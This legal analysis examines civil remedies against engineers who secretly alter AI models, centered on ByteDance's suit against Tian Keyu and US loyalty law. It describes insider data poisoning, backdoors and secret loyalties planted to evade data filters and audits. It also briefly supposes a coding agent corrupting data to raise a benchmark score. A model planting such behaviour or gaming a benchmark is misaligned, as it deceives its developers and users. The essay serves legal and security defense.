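# Civil remedies against AI engineers who secretly alter models: the duty of loyalty, forfeiture of pay and employment contracts

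## What an engineer can do to a model, and what civil law can be asked to do about it

Civil remedies are court orders that require one private party to pay another money, hand over property, or stop doing something. When one of its engineers secretly damages a model or plants hidden behavior in it, an AI company can claim the cost of repair, demand back the salary it paid during the deception, pursue any bribe, and ask a judge to freeze the engineer's bank accounts or bar the engineer from company systems. Judges developed most of this law long ago in disputes over employees who took kickbacks or ran rival businesses on the side, and few courts have had to apply it to an altered AI system. The case that has drawn the most attention was brought in Beijing against an intern.

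### ByteDance's suit against Tian Keyu

Tian Keyu, a graduate student at Peking University, was an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, from 2021 to August 2024. In an internal notice on November 5, 2024, the company alleged that he had tampered with code in June and July of that year to disrupt a research project's training runs, in which a model learns from data. According to the notice, he did so because he resented how the team allocated its resources. ByteDance had dismissed him in August and told his university. It also reported him to two anti-fraud alliances of Chinese companies (Xu, 2024, *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*).

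ByteDance apparently sued only as a second choice. According to company insiders cited in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), ByteDance first left the matter to the university, but Tian repeatedly denied the attack, blamed other interns and complained to the police about false rumors. The Haidian District People's Court in Beijing accepted the case on November 25, 2024. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies and their employees often sue each other, but Insurance Journal (2024) said it was unusual to sue an intern, and for so much money. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the amount was consistent with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

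Social media users had already claimed much larger damage, saying that the attack hit 8,000 GPUs, the chips used for training, and cost the company $10 million or more. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, attributed the loss figure to those posts, although Fortune's headline presented it as fact. ByteDance called the claims seriously exaggerated. It said the attack affected only a research project within the commercial technology team, according to Wang and Jin in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

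The Beijing court has since ruled at first instance. Bloomberg's journalists read the judgment, and according to the summary of their report in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), the court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (roughly $75,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit all his wages. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the court rejected ByteDance's demand for an apology and its 8 million yuan claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs that don't depend on a contract. It also quotes Tian as saying that the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs. If he is right, the 500,000 yuan may already include the forfeited wages. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. No settlement has been made public, nor has the date of the first judgment.

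The company won about a sixteenth of what it asked for, under the contract. Phoenix does not report the court's reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges found the loss unproved or thought that a tort claim did not fit the facts at all. The difference matters to an employer's lawyer because better accounting might fix the first problem but not the second.

The two sides also disagree about what happened. On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering with a colleague's runs. He said he had asked GPT to write a program that would stop or freeze them, and that he did this by hand about five times in about ten days. He said he was retaliating against an intern who had been killing other people's computing jobs. Former colleagues responded with a long document, which three of them endorsed by name. They allege four months of interference, first with LlamaGen, an intern-led project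 on no more than 100 GPUs, and then with Goku, a video-generation project to which ByteDance was moving far more computing power.

The damage they describe would be hard to price. Faults came and went on a few machines among many, and the team could not tell whether the hardware, the data, the settings or the code was to blame. Testing each guess meant setting up another run and waiting for it. According to the colleagues, Tian took part in the debugging meetings. On July 30, 2024, a team member happened to notice altered code in PyTorch, a standard software library for training models, on one machine. Only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in to it, and the next day colleagues found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory. Phoenix checked the three signatories' backgrounds and thought the document genuine, at least in part, but that is far from proof of its contents. Neither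 ByteDance nor Tian had responded to it when the article came out.

### Sabotage and subversion

Tian's alleged interference slowed a project down. An engineer could also leave a model working perfectly well but make it serve somebody else. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from secret modification, separates these two kinds of attack. Model sabotage degrades what a model can do, while model subversion embeds malicious behavior so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests.

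An engineer who slips corrupted examples into a coding model's training data, so that the finished model programs worse than it should, sabotages the model. The engineer subverts it if the finished model programs as well as its makers hoped but leaves a subtle security hole whenever it recognizes the software of a US government contractor. Banerjee and Aarne's report opens with a scenario much like the second.

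The second example involves a backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne describe a range that runs from a general political slant, which testers can expose by asking enough political questions, through backdoors to secret loyalties, where a model acts in someone's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

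Opinions differ on how close models are to the top of the range, where they could scheme for an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the intelligence and awareness to do so, but expected that to change soon. The worry in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, rests on a looser definition, under which it is enough that a model's outputs favor a particular actor without users or auditors knowing. On that definition, researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties that escape black-box auditing, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. An employer has reason to prefer the looser definition, because an engineer who plants the bias has done wrong however capably the model acts on it.

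Insiders are well placed to do this. Outsiders can post poisoned text on the public internet and hope that a company collects it. But most of the data for post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior, comes from private sources. An employee can reach that data, study the filters that screen it, and write examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely. They warn about executives, who can override security controls, and about junior engineers, who handle data and model weights directly and attract less notice. They think severe legal consequences provide some deterrence, but they offer no evidence on how much.

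The two kinds of attack would put an employer in different positions in court. Sabotage tends to show up in benchmark scores, so the company learns that something is wrong, even if it takes months to learn why. After a subversion every ordinary measure may look fine. The company may not know that it has anyone to sue, and once it does know, it must justify the expense of replacing a model that appears to work. (Whether engineers can instead find the hidden change and remove it is a technical question with a large effect on the bill.)

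Tian's case fits these categories only loosely. Banerjee and Aarne exclude attacks that introduce bugs into the training infrastructure, and halting a colleague's runs is closer to that than to corrupting a model. The legal questions are much the same, though, so it makes sense to count disrupting a model's training as sabotage too. No outside person, company or state is known to have paid for the interference, so the Beijing judgment offers only limited guidance about subversion on someone's behalf.

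### What an employer can ask of a court

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal, under that person's control. Employees are agents of their employer, which has more control over them than most principals have over their agents. It may direct how they do their work, whereas a business that hires an outside contractor usually specifies only the result. An engineer who prepares training data acts as the company's agent and owes it loyalty for as long as the job lasts, even if the employment contract has no loyalty clause. If the engineer takes a sponsor's money to alter the model, they are working for a second principal without the company's knowledge.

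AI researchers use "principal" in another sense. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the principal is the actor whose interests the model secretly advances, which in the example above would be the sponsor. A lawyer reading that paper, or an engineer reading a complaint, could easily confuse the parties. From here on, "principal" means the employer.

The employer decides whether to bring a civil suit, pays for it, and can settle it on any terms the other side accepts. In a criminal case, the employer can hand over its evidence and press for charges, but a prosecutor decides whether to bring them. The standard of proof also differs. In most US civil claims, the employer must show that its account is more likely true than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). English courts apply the same test, called the "balance of probabilities". Some claims require stronger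 proof, including fraud in certain US states. Chinese courts generally require a civil claimant to show a high degree of likelihood. US and English prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This difference matters when the evidence consists of login records and files in a directory, from which someone has to infer who did what and why.

A civil claimant faces a lower burden of proof than a prosecutor, but the penalties are weaker. A civil court can award money, order the return of property, or forbid conduct. A judge can jail a person who defies such an order, but only a criminal court can imprison someone as punishment for the original wrong. Civil and criminal cases can proceed at the same time, though criminal computer and sabotage law has its own uncertainties. Banerjee and Aarne note that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against employees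 who subvert a model through access they legitimately hold.

A court can also base a civil money award on either the victim's loss, which is compensation, or the wrongdoer's profit, which is disgorgement. An employer may be able to get disgorgement, an order to hand over money gained through wrongdoing, without proving any loss. Forfeiture of pay is closer to disgorgement. ByteDance lost its claim for compensation but won one that, by Tian's own account, came to roughly what he had earned.

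### Three tests and an invented engineer

A remedy can be worth having because it would deter an ordinary engineer, because it undoes the change to the model or at least pays for undoing it, or because it works quickly. Speed matters because a tampered model may stay in use until the remedy takes effect.

The ByteDance case is discouraging on the first question, but it is a single, unusual case. By October 2026 Tian had raised nearly $30 million for a start-up that investors valued at $200 million. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes him as accepting the court's award, apologizing to the company, and conceding that the publicity had been good for his business. But Tian was the first author of a paper that won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, days after the court took the case. Few engineers could rely on such a prize to attract investors, and a dismissal that other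 employers hear about might hurt most people far more than paying $75,000 would.

The judgment did not give the team back its lost months. Tian's colleagues found the altered code themselves, long before any judge was involved. The company also acted faster than the court. Tian recalled that it cut off his access soon after it caught him, and that he could no longer open its messaging app. The first judgment came within about 22 months after the court accepted the case, and the appeal has added to that.

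A case involving an intern's wages and a stalled research project is a poor guide to one in which a sponsor pays a senior engineer to subvert a commercial system. The following example is invented, and later calculations will use its round figures.

An engineer at a US AI company earns $25,000 a month in salary and $125,000 a month in vesting stock, which the company has promised and which becomes the engineer's property in monthly portions. The engineer has $4 million in savings and $3 million in unvested stock, equal to two more years of vesting at the current rate. A sponsor pays the engineer a further $3 million to plant a hidden behavior in the company's main model. The company discovers the tampering after 14 months. In that time it has paid the engineer $350,000 in salary, and stock worth $1.75 million has vested. Retraining the model costs $60 million, six times the total of the savings,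 the unvested stock and the sponsor's payment.

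## Showing that an ordinary engineer broke a duty to the employer

Suppose the engineer in the invented example signed only an offer letter giving the salary and the stock grant. The letter has no confidentiality clause, and no company rule forbids employees from hiding behavior in a model. The company can still sue, because employees owe a duty of loyalty even if they never agreed to it in writing. Courts and scholars disagree about how strict that duty is for an employee who isn't a manager.

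The disagreement matters mostly because it affects what the engineer may have to pay. A court may order a fiduciary, someone who holds special trust or discretion over another's affairs, to give up the gains from a breach (disgorgement), whereas someone who has only broken a contract normally owes the other side its losses. An employer that struggles to put a figure on its loss will therefore want the court to treat the engineer as a fiduciary.

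### The two Restatements

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which set out judge-made law as numbered rules. Courts don't have to follow them, but many do. Two Restatements have different rules on employees' duties to their employers.

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), every employee is an agent and every agent is a fiduciary. A warehouse clerk and a chief scientist therefore owe the same kinds of duties, though what those duties require in practice depends on the job. *Employee Fiduciary Duties* (Cooney, 2009) examines each rule, and most of them closely fit the hypothetical engineer.

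| Section | What the employee must do | What the invented engineer did |
|---|---|---|
| 8.01 | Act loyally for the employer's benefit in everything connected with the job | Worked on the model for the sponsor's benefit |
| 8.02 | Take no material benefit from a third party for using the position | Took $3 million |
| 8.04 | Give no help to the employer's competitors | A breach only if the sponsor competes with the company |
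| 8.05 | Keep the employer's property and confidential information out of private or third-party projects | Spent company computing power, and knowledge of its data filters, on the sponsor's project |
| 8.09 | Stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions | Had a login that allowed the change, but no permission to make it |
| 8.10 | Avoid conduct likely to damage the employer's enterprise | Put a hidden behavior into the main product |
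| 8.11 | Make a reasonable effort to pass on facts the employer would want | Kept quiet for 14 months |

Under section 8.09, an engineer's authority depends on what the company has actually agreed to let them do. The engineer's obvious defense is that the company's own systems let the change through, but a login only makes the change possible. A company that gives an engineer write access has not agreed to a stranger's backdoor.

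Under section 8.01 of the Restatement of Employment Law (2015), an employee's duty of loyalty depends on their position. Employees in a position of "trust and confidence" owe a fiduciary duty of loyalty in matters related to their work. The commentary limits this group to people who do managerial, professional or similarly skilled work with substantial discretion and without close supervision. An employee outside that group who comes into possession of trade secrets owes a limited fiduciary duty concerning those secrets. Other employees may owe an implied contractual duty of loyalty, depending on the job.

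Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter (chief drafter) for the Agency Restatement and also advised on the other, thinks both answers have problems. If all employees are fiduciaries, the law of agency covers many people who never deal with outsiders on the firm's behalf. A company facing a wrongful-dismissal suit can also counterclaim for disloyalty, which may frighten off people with good claims. If only trusted employees are fiduciaries, employers will have their staff sign statements that they hold positions of trust. DeMott (2015) points out in *Relationships of Trust and Confidence in the Workplace* that such a form may go into a personnel file without the employee having paid attention to it, and that its drafters cannot foresee everything. A judge would still have to decide whether the label binds someone whose job doesn't fit it.

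Other scholars would shrink the duty or abolish it. Most US employees work at will, so either side can end the job at any time for almost any reason. Riedy and Sperduto, in *At-Will Fiduciaries*, argue that an employer with that freedom has no fair claim to loyalty in return. An employee who fears sudden dismissal may sensibly prepare to set up a competing business. The law permits preparing but forbids competing, and they consider that line nearly impossible to draw in advance. They would keep only the contract duty of good faith and fair dealing. Fisk and Barry, whose article Charles Sullivan reviews for Jotwell, also object that the duty is one-sided. They add that "loyalty" has no content beyond trade-secret law, the rules against taking an employer's business opportunities, and claims for interfering with contracts.

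Cooney worries that if a stock clerk owes the same loyalty as a vice president, the clerk faces the same harsh remedies, including loss of pay. Cooney would limit the full duty to people with real discretion, much as Wisconsin's courts limit it to "key employees", and leave employers to protect themselves against everyone else by contract.

These objections have little force when the employee is a saboteur, because nearly all of them concern people with a legitimate interest in leaving for a rival or earning a second income. Nobody has a comparable career interest in planting a trigger in an employer's model, and a court could hardly treat doing so as good faith in Riedy and Sperduto's sense. Selmi (2012) makes a more awkward point for employers in *The Restatement's Supersized Duty of Loyalty Provision*, which is that loyalty claims have generally succeeded only when an employee left to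 start a competing business. If Selmi is right, a company alleging sabotage may have the principle on its side but find very few decided cases like its own.

The law also varies by state. In *Dalton v. Camp* (2001), North Carolina's Supreme Court refused to recognize disloyalty as a separate claim and treated it only as an employer's defense to a wrongful-dismissal suit. Georgia's courts don't extend the duty of loyalty to low-level employees. A federal court applying Massachusetts law in 2008 held that the duty doesn't cover rank-and-file employees unless special circumstances show trust and confidence. New York enforces the duty largely by making disloyal employees forfeit pay. In California, where many of the leading AI companies have their offices, a recent appellate decision favored employers.

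### Guild Mortgage and the California Labor Code

Guild and CrossCountry are rival home lenders. According to Guild, CrossCountry spent 18 months from January 2020 working with employees of Guild's branch in Kirkland, Washington, to take the branch's staff and business. While still on Guild's payroll, the employees allegedly recruited their colleagues for CrossCountry and moved customers and pending loan applications to it. Virtually the whole branch then resigned. An arbitrator had already found against the branch manager, a senior loan officer and an operations manager when Guild sought to hold CrossCountry liable for helping them.

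A claim for aiding a tort requires an underlying tort. In *Guild Mortgage Company LLC v. CrossCountry Mortgage LLC*, the trial judge rejected such a claim, finding that the three employees had owed Guild no duty that could support it. The California Court of Appeal reversed on May 27, 2026. It held that an employee owes the employer undivided loyalty while employed, and breaks that duty by acting in a way "inimical to the best interests of the employer". The duty covered the loan officer and the operations manager as well as the branch manager, and the employer can enforce it in tort.

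The obstacle was *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare* (2018), in which another panel had said that an employee's duty to keep information confidential came from her confidentiality agreement, so breaking it would be a breach of contract and not a tort. The Guild court did not follow *AMN* because that panel had not considered the earlier California loyalty cases or section 2863 of the Labor Code, and because the precedents it relied on do not rule out tort remedies when a breach of contract also violates social policy, as secretly working for a competitor does. Most federal judges applying California law had already reached the Guild court's view, and one had extended the duty to sales clerks and laborers. But in 2011 a judge in the litigation between the toy makers Mattel and MGA had held that ordinary employees owe no such duty.

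The Court of Appeal was ruling on whether the complaint stated a claim, so it took Guild's allegations as true. A California trial judge who meets two conflicting appellate decisions may follow either until the state's Supreme Court chooses between them, so an engineer's lawyer will still cite AMN. Guild called the scheme an attempt to "sabotage" its branch, but what it lost was staff and customers, and a judge would have to extend the reasoning to a damaged model. That extension seems small, because wrecking the employer's product is at least as hostile to its interests as poaching its customers.

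California's Labor Code also sets out duties that employees owe their employers. Under section 2856, an employee must substantially comply with the employer's directions unless doing so is impossible or unlawful, or would impose new and unreasonable burdens. Under section 2863, an employee who has private business similar to the employer's must always put the employer's first. Under section 2860, whatever an employee acquires by virtue of the job, apart from pay, belongs to the employer, which helps an employer pursue an engineer who took a sponsor's money. *Poaching Employees, Customers, and Pipelines* (California Employment Law Report, 2026) treats sections 2860 and 2863 together as the Code's duty of loyalty.

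Under section 2865, an employee guilty of a "culpable degree of negligence" must pay for the damage it causes. Sabotage is worse than negligence, but the section gives the employer a fallback if it can prove that the engineer corrupted the training data and cannot prove that it was deliberate.

### Applying the duty to a tampered model

California courts break a loyalty claim into three elements: a relationship that creates the duty, a breach, and damage that the breach caused.

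Payroll records are usually enough to prove the employment relationship. They may not be if the person came through a staffing firm or worked as a contractor, as many people who test AI models do. The Agency Restatement may help in those cases, because a person can become an agent by mutual consent, without being an employee or even having a contract.

Breach is harder to prove, because engineers who train models change them all day and many of those changes make the model worse. A failed experiment isn't disloyal. Tampering differs in its purpose, which the employer has to infer from evidence such as a trigger that serves no research aim, a misleading description attached to the altered code, or an unexplained payment. The employer also has to show that this engineer made the change, and not someone else using the same machine. ByteDance's team traced its altered code to a machine that only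 two people had logged in to, and many companies would have weaker evidence.

The engineer's motive can determine which rules support a claim. The invented engineer took money for using the job, which is disloyal under either Restatement. Tian Keyu, by his own account, was retaliating, and no sponsor is known to have paid him. The Employment Restatement lists three ways to breach the duty: competing with the employer, using or disclosing its trade secrets against its interests, and misappropriating its property or otherwise self-dealing through the position. Killing a colleague's training run out of spite fits none of them well, because the saboteur takes nothing. Sections 8.09 and 8.10 of the Agency Restatement easily cover it, as does California's broad test of acting against the employer's best interests. A company whose saboteur acted from a grudge should therefore plead the agency rules,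 and breach of instructions alongside disloyalty.

An engineer who subverted a model will argue that it still works and the company has suffered no damage. The company can answer that it has had to investigate and then repair or replace the model. Proving some damage is much easier than establishing how much of that expense the company can recover in court.

### Is a training engineer a fiduciary?

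Of the three employees in Guild, the court treated only the branch manager as a potential fiduciary. He ran an office, hired people and supervised dozens of them. Most California cases on this point concern officers, and the usual test is whether they took part in management. A training engineer with no staff or budget doesn't seem to meet that test.

But the court in Guild also said that the test is how much trust, confidence and discretion the employer has placed in the person, and that a title doesn't decide the matter. An AI company's lawyer will rely heavily on this. The engineer's lawyer will answer that every fiduciary in those cases was in charge of something, and that an engineer has very little discretion when colleagues review each change and the machines log each keystroke.

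Access determines how much harm an engineer could do, while discretion is the judgment that the employer left to them. An engineer who decides which examples go into the post-training data, where nobody will read them one by one, exercises real discretion. Someone who launches jobs from scripts that other people wrote may have the same file permissions but almost no discretion. By this measure, the hypothetical senior engineer, who receives $150,000 a month in salary and stock, is probably a fiduciary under either Restatement and has a fair chance of being one under Guild. A junior engineer probably isn't, unless the contract makes them one. That leaves a gap, since junior engineers are among the insiders who worry Banerjee and Aarne.

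Fiduciary claims have reached employees below executive rank. DeMott cites law-firm associates, who manage nobody but have faced such claims for sending clients elsewhere, and a 1968 case in which a federal appeals court treated a mining company's geologist as a fiduciary for insider-trading purposes. DeMott also notes that the Employment Restatement leaves out employees who exercise a lot of judgment under intense monitoring, a description that fits work at a careful AI company fairly well.

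An employer can also base its claim on trade secrets. Under the Employment Restatement, even a junior employee who holds trade secrets owes a limited fiduciary duty, and breaches it by using a secret against the employer's interests as well as by disclosing it. The company's data filters may well be a trade secret. If so, an engineer who studies them in order to write poisoned examples that will get past them has used the secret against its owner, even without disclosing it to anyone. No court appears to have decided such a case, and the argument does not cover an engineer who edits a file without needing any secret to do it.

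A sponsor might also place its own person in the company. DeMott discusses a man who took an unpaid internship at the Council on American-Islamic Relations to remove documents and secretly film its staff for a hostile documentary. He never returned the confidentiality agreement. In 2014 a federal court in Washington held that whether he was a fiduciary depended on whether he had understood himself to be bound, a question it left for trial. DeMott thinks this is the wrong test and would hold an impostor to the duties of the role he pretended to fill. Her rule would be much better for AI companies, since a planted engineer can always claim that he never meant his promises.

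The UK separates the two levels of duty more sharply. Acas, Britain's workplace conciliation service, explains in *Trust, confidence and fidelity* that every employee owes an implied duty of fidelity. This duty forbids making secret profits, competing with the employer and sharing its confidential information. Agency and casual workers are unlikely to owe it because they are unlikely to be employees. An engineer who takes a sponsor's money plainly breaches this duty, but the remedies are narrower. In *Protecting the employer's interests*, Brightmine lists dismissal, an injunction against a continuing breach, and damages that restore the employer's position. Courts may order an account of profits, the English form of disgorgement, for a breach of fiduciary obligation, but they do so for a breach of contract only in exceptional circumstances. An English employer therefore has even more reason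 to argue that its engineer was a fiduciary.

### Saying nothing afterwards

An engineer who alters a model and is still silent months later may have broken a second duty, the duty to disclose. Section 8.11 of the Agency Restatement requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would wish to have, and a company would want to know that its main model has a backdoor. But under the Employment Restatement, an employee who isn't a fiduciary has no general duty to volunteer information unless an agreement requires it.

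The engineer's silence lets the employer argue that the breach lasted the whole 14 months, not just the day the file changed, which affects how much pay is at stake. It also links the engineer to costs that grew with the delay, such as those from later models trained on the altered model's outputs. A colleague who had no part in the change but found out about it and kept quiet can also be liable, provided that the colleague is a fiduciary.

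In an example DeMott borrows from a philosopher, Bob spills coffee on Sue's laptop and then dips her cat's paws in cold coffee so that she will blame the cat. Bob tells no lie, but DeMott thinks this active concealment may amount to fraud by conduct. If an engineer sits in on the debugging meetings, as Tian allegedly did, and points the team toward faulty hardware, the employer doesn't need to argue about whether the engineer had a duty to speak.

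### When an AI coding agent typed the code

Engineers now have coding agents write much of their code, as Tian says he did with GPT, but this makes little difference to the loyalty claim. Legal agency requires two persons who both consent to the relationship, so the software is a tool and the engineer is the one who acted. California's computer-tampering statute likewise covers a person who *causes* unauthorized access as well as one who gains it directly.

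The use of an AI agent may even help the employer. Someone had to tell the agent what to build, and if the company keeps those instructions, it has a written record of that person's purpose, which is the hardest thing to prove in these cases.

The case is harder if the engineer says that the agent did it unasked. Perhaps the engineer told the agent only to raise a benchmark score, and it corrupted the data along the way. If that is true, the engineer hasn't been disloyal, though accepting a change to a major model without reading it may be culpable negligence under section 2865. The excuse no longer works once the engineer learns what the agent did, leaves it in place and chooses not to mention it.

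### "My manager approved it"

Consent is a defense to disloyalty, but its requirements are strict. Under section 8.06 of the Agency Restatement, the employee must have obtained it in good faith, disclosed every material fact they knew or should have known about, and otherwise dealt fairly. The consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that could be expected in the ordinary course of the job. A manager who approved a change described as a data-cleaning fix consented only to that fix. The engineer also cannot argue that the company would have agreed if asked, or that it benefited from the change. DeMott explains that the law gives hypothetical consent no weight because agents would otherwise be tempted to break the rules first and hope that things turned out well.

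The defense is stronger if the manager knew everything and gave the order. Employees must generally obey their employer's directions, and section 2802 of the California Labor Code requires the employer to cover the losses they incur by doing so. This applies even to unlawful directions, unless the employee believed at the time that they were unlawful. An engineer who honestly believed that a hidden trigger was an authorized security test may therefore owe nothing, and could have a claim against the company.

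Still, the principal is the company, and a manager is only one of its agents. If the sponsor was paying the manager too, courts generally won't treat the company as knowing what the manager knew while working against it. The main question is then what the engineer believed. It would be hard for the engineer to claim that an order seemed like company business if it arrived on a private phone with a request to keep it from the security team. The question is harder when the order comes from someone more senior. Almost any engineer would take a chief executive's approval as the company's decision, and a court may be slow to blame the engineer for that.

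### Acting from conscience

Now suppose that nobody paid the engineer to alter the model. They became convinced that it could help someone build a chemical weapon, raised the concern once without result, and secretly spoiled the training data so that the finished model would be bad at chemistry. Many readers will have more sympathy for this person than for one who sold a backdoor.

The loyalty rules make no exception for good motives. The claim that the change served the company's true interests by sparing it a catastrophe is the argument from benefit again, and it fails because the company did not actually consent. An employer is entitled to make its own decisions about its product, including bad ones, within the law. The engineer may refuse an unlawful direction under section 2856, and may report or resign, but may not secretly replace the company's decision with their own.

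Judges have accepted even milder disloyalty as grounds for dismissal, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *National Labor Relations Board v. Local Union No. 1229* (1953). Technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in dispute with their employer over how it could dismiss them. They picketed for weeks in their free time, on full pay and without objection. Then some of them distributed 5,000 handbills in which they mocked the station's programs and asked whether its owners thought Charlotte a second-class city. The handbills did not mention the labor dispute. The company fired ten people, and the labor board ordered it to reinstate one who had played no part. The Supreme Court let the other nine dismissals stand, and the majority wrote that there is "no more elemental cause for discharge" than disloyalty. The Court ruled this way even though the board had found no willful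 misstatement of fact and considered the technicians' ultimate aim lawful.

That case concerned whether workers could keep their jobs under federal labor law, not whether they owed damages, and the dissenting justices objected that Congress had written nothing about discharge "for disloyalty". But the technicians signed their handbills as technicians and did not interfere with the broadcasts. An engineer who secretly alters the product has a weaker case on both counts.

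California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does protect some employees who report dangers. It added whistleblower rules to the Labor Code for companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or have begun to. Under section 1107.1, such a company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a boss or a suitably placed colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Such companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

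These protections are limited. Section 1107 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, criticizes the high level of harm required and the vagueness about who is covered. Its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also notes that contractors fall outside the rules, that the Act doesn't expressly protect going to the press, and that the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. In January 2026 LawAI counted only xAI and OpenAI as companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold. Employees elsewhere must rely on California's older general statute, section 1102.5, which protects all employees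 but only when they report illegality, not danger alone.

The conscience defense fails because the statute protects disclosing information, and spoiling a dataset discloses nothing. This is so even though a worried engineer could fairly complain that the lawful route is narrow and may not work, which is the best argument for the defense. Spoiling a dataset may even cause what the Act is meant to prevent, because an unauthorized modification of model weights that leads to injury or property damage is a "critical safety incident", which the company must report to the state.

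By his own account, Devin Kim raised his safety concerns openly. Kim joined xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that he pressed for safety measures on the chatbot Grok, and that the co-founder who supervised him rejected them and fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present to company leaders on AI safety. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, and no court has tested his account. SB 53's whistleblower rules took effect only in January 2026, after his dismissal. That may be why his complaint, as 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026) summarizes it, names kinds of law that xAI might have broken, from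 consumer protection to the rules on weapons and explosives.

Kim is suing xAI, his former employer, for damages. If he had secretly retrained Grok to behave as he thought it should, xAI could have sued him, and his warnings, however well founded, would have served mainly as evidence of motive.

An engineer might report a danger and later sabotage the model. The sabotage doesn't cancel the protection for the report. If the engineer shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. That is a higher standard than the company faces in its own claim for disloyalty, so login records that are enough to prove the tampering claim might not be enough to defeat the engineer's suit over the firing.

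## Writing the employment contract before anything goes wrong

Some of an engineer's best defenses depend on gaps in the paperwork. If nobody wrote down what engineers may do to a model, an engineer can claim that write access implied permission, and a junior engineer can claim to have had no duty to admit the change. An employer can close both gaps with written terms on the first day, and can also arrange to keep stock that it would otherwise have to sue to recover. But California, where many of the engineers work, voids some of the terms a company would most like to have, and makes employers pay for merely including one of them.

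### Undisclosed changes and the duty to own up

The most useful term is a promise not to change a model, its training data or its training code without recording the change truthfully. The employer then only has to show that the engineer made a change and hid it, not why the engineer did so, which a loyalty claim usually requires. An engineer breaches the promise by falsely describing even a small edit, whatever the motive, but not by running an honestly logged experiment that ruins a training run.

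The promise also helps the employer in a claim against a sponsor. Guild's employees had signed terms on confidentiality and on soliciting customers and colleagues, and California Employment Law Report notes that these terms supported Guild's claim that CrossCountry had interfered with its contracts. A sponsor who knowingly pays an engineer to break a written promise risks the same claim.

The ban on hidden changes also matters under computer-tampering law. Section 502 of California's Penal Code covers people who knowingly alter data without permission, but it exempts acts reasonably necessary to a person's assigned work. An engineer who has signed the ban could hardly argue that a hidden change was necessary. Private rules matter less under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not exceed their authorized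 access merely by using it for an improper purpose.

An overly broad ban on unrecorded changes may fail, because coding agents make many edits that nobody reads in full. If the whole team breaks the rule every week and managers do nothing, a judge may conclude that the company waived it. The contract should therefore say where to record a change and how much detail is enough.

A ban in a contract also brings contract remedies, which are narrower than those for a tort. The employer can recover only losses that the parties could have foreseen when they signed, and California allows no punitive damages for breach of contract alone. A sentence acknowledging that a hidden change may force the company to retrain a model helps show that this loss was foreseeable. Another should state that the contract adds to the duty of loyalty rather than replacing it. Otherwise the engineer's lawyer will cite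 *AMN* and argue that the duty comes only from the contract.

A contract clause requiring employees to report their own breaches closes the gap that the Employment Restatement leaves for employees who aren't fiduciaries, and it makes every month of silence a further breach. English law has a similar gap, because the House of Lords held in *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932) that employees need not confess their own misconduct, although senior people may have to.

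Most engineers who plant a backdoor will not obey a clause telling them to report it. But only the engineer may know what triggers it, and a clause that reduces the penalty for confessing early gives someone who is having second thoughts a reason to reveal the trigger. That person has a reason to stay silent if the contract takes everything from anyone who confesses.

Many companies would put these rules in a code of conduct. But many codes begin with a statement that they are not a contract, which lawyers insert so that dismissed employees can't sue on them. That statement may also prevent the company from suing on the code. The company can address this with a separate page, signed at hiring and again each year, in which the employee promises to follow the parts on model changes and outside payments. Morgan Stanley relied on its code of conduct and a New York choice-of-law clause when it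 recovered pay from the hedge-fund manager Joseph Skowron. An employer should also give notice before it changes the code, because a judge may decline to enforce promises that one side can rewrite at will.

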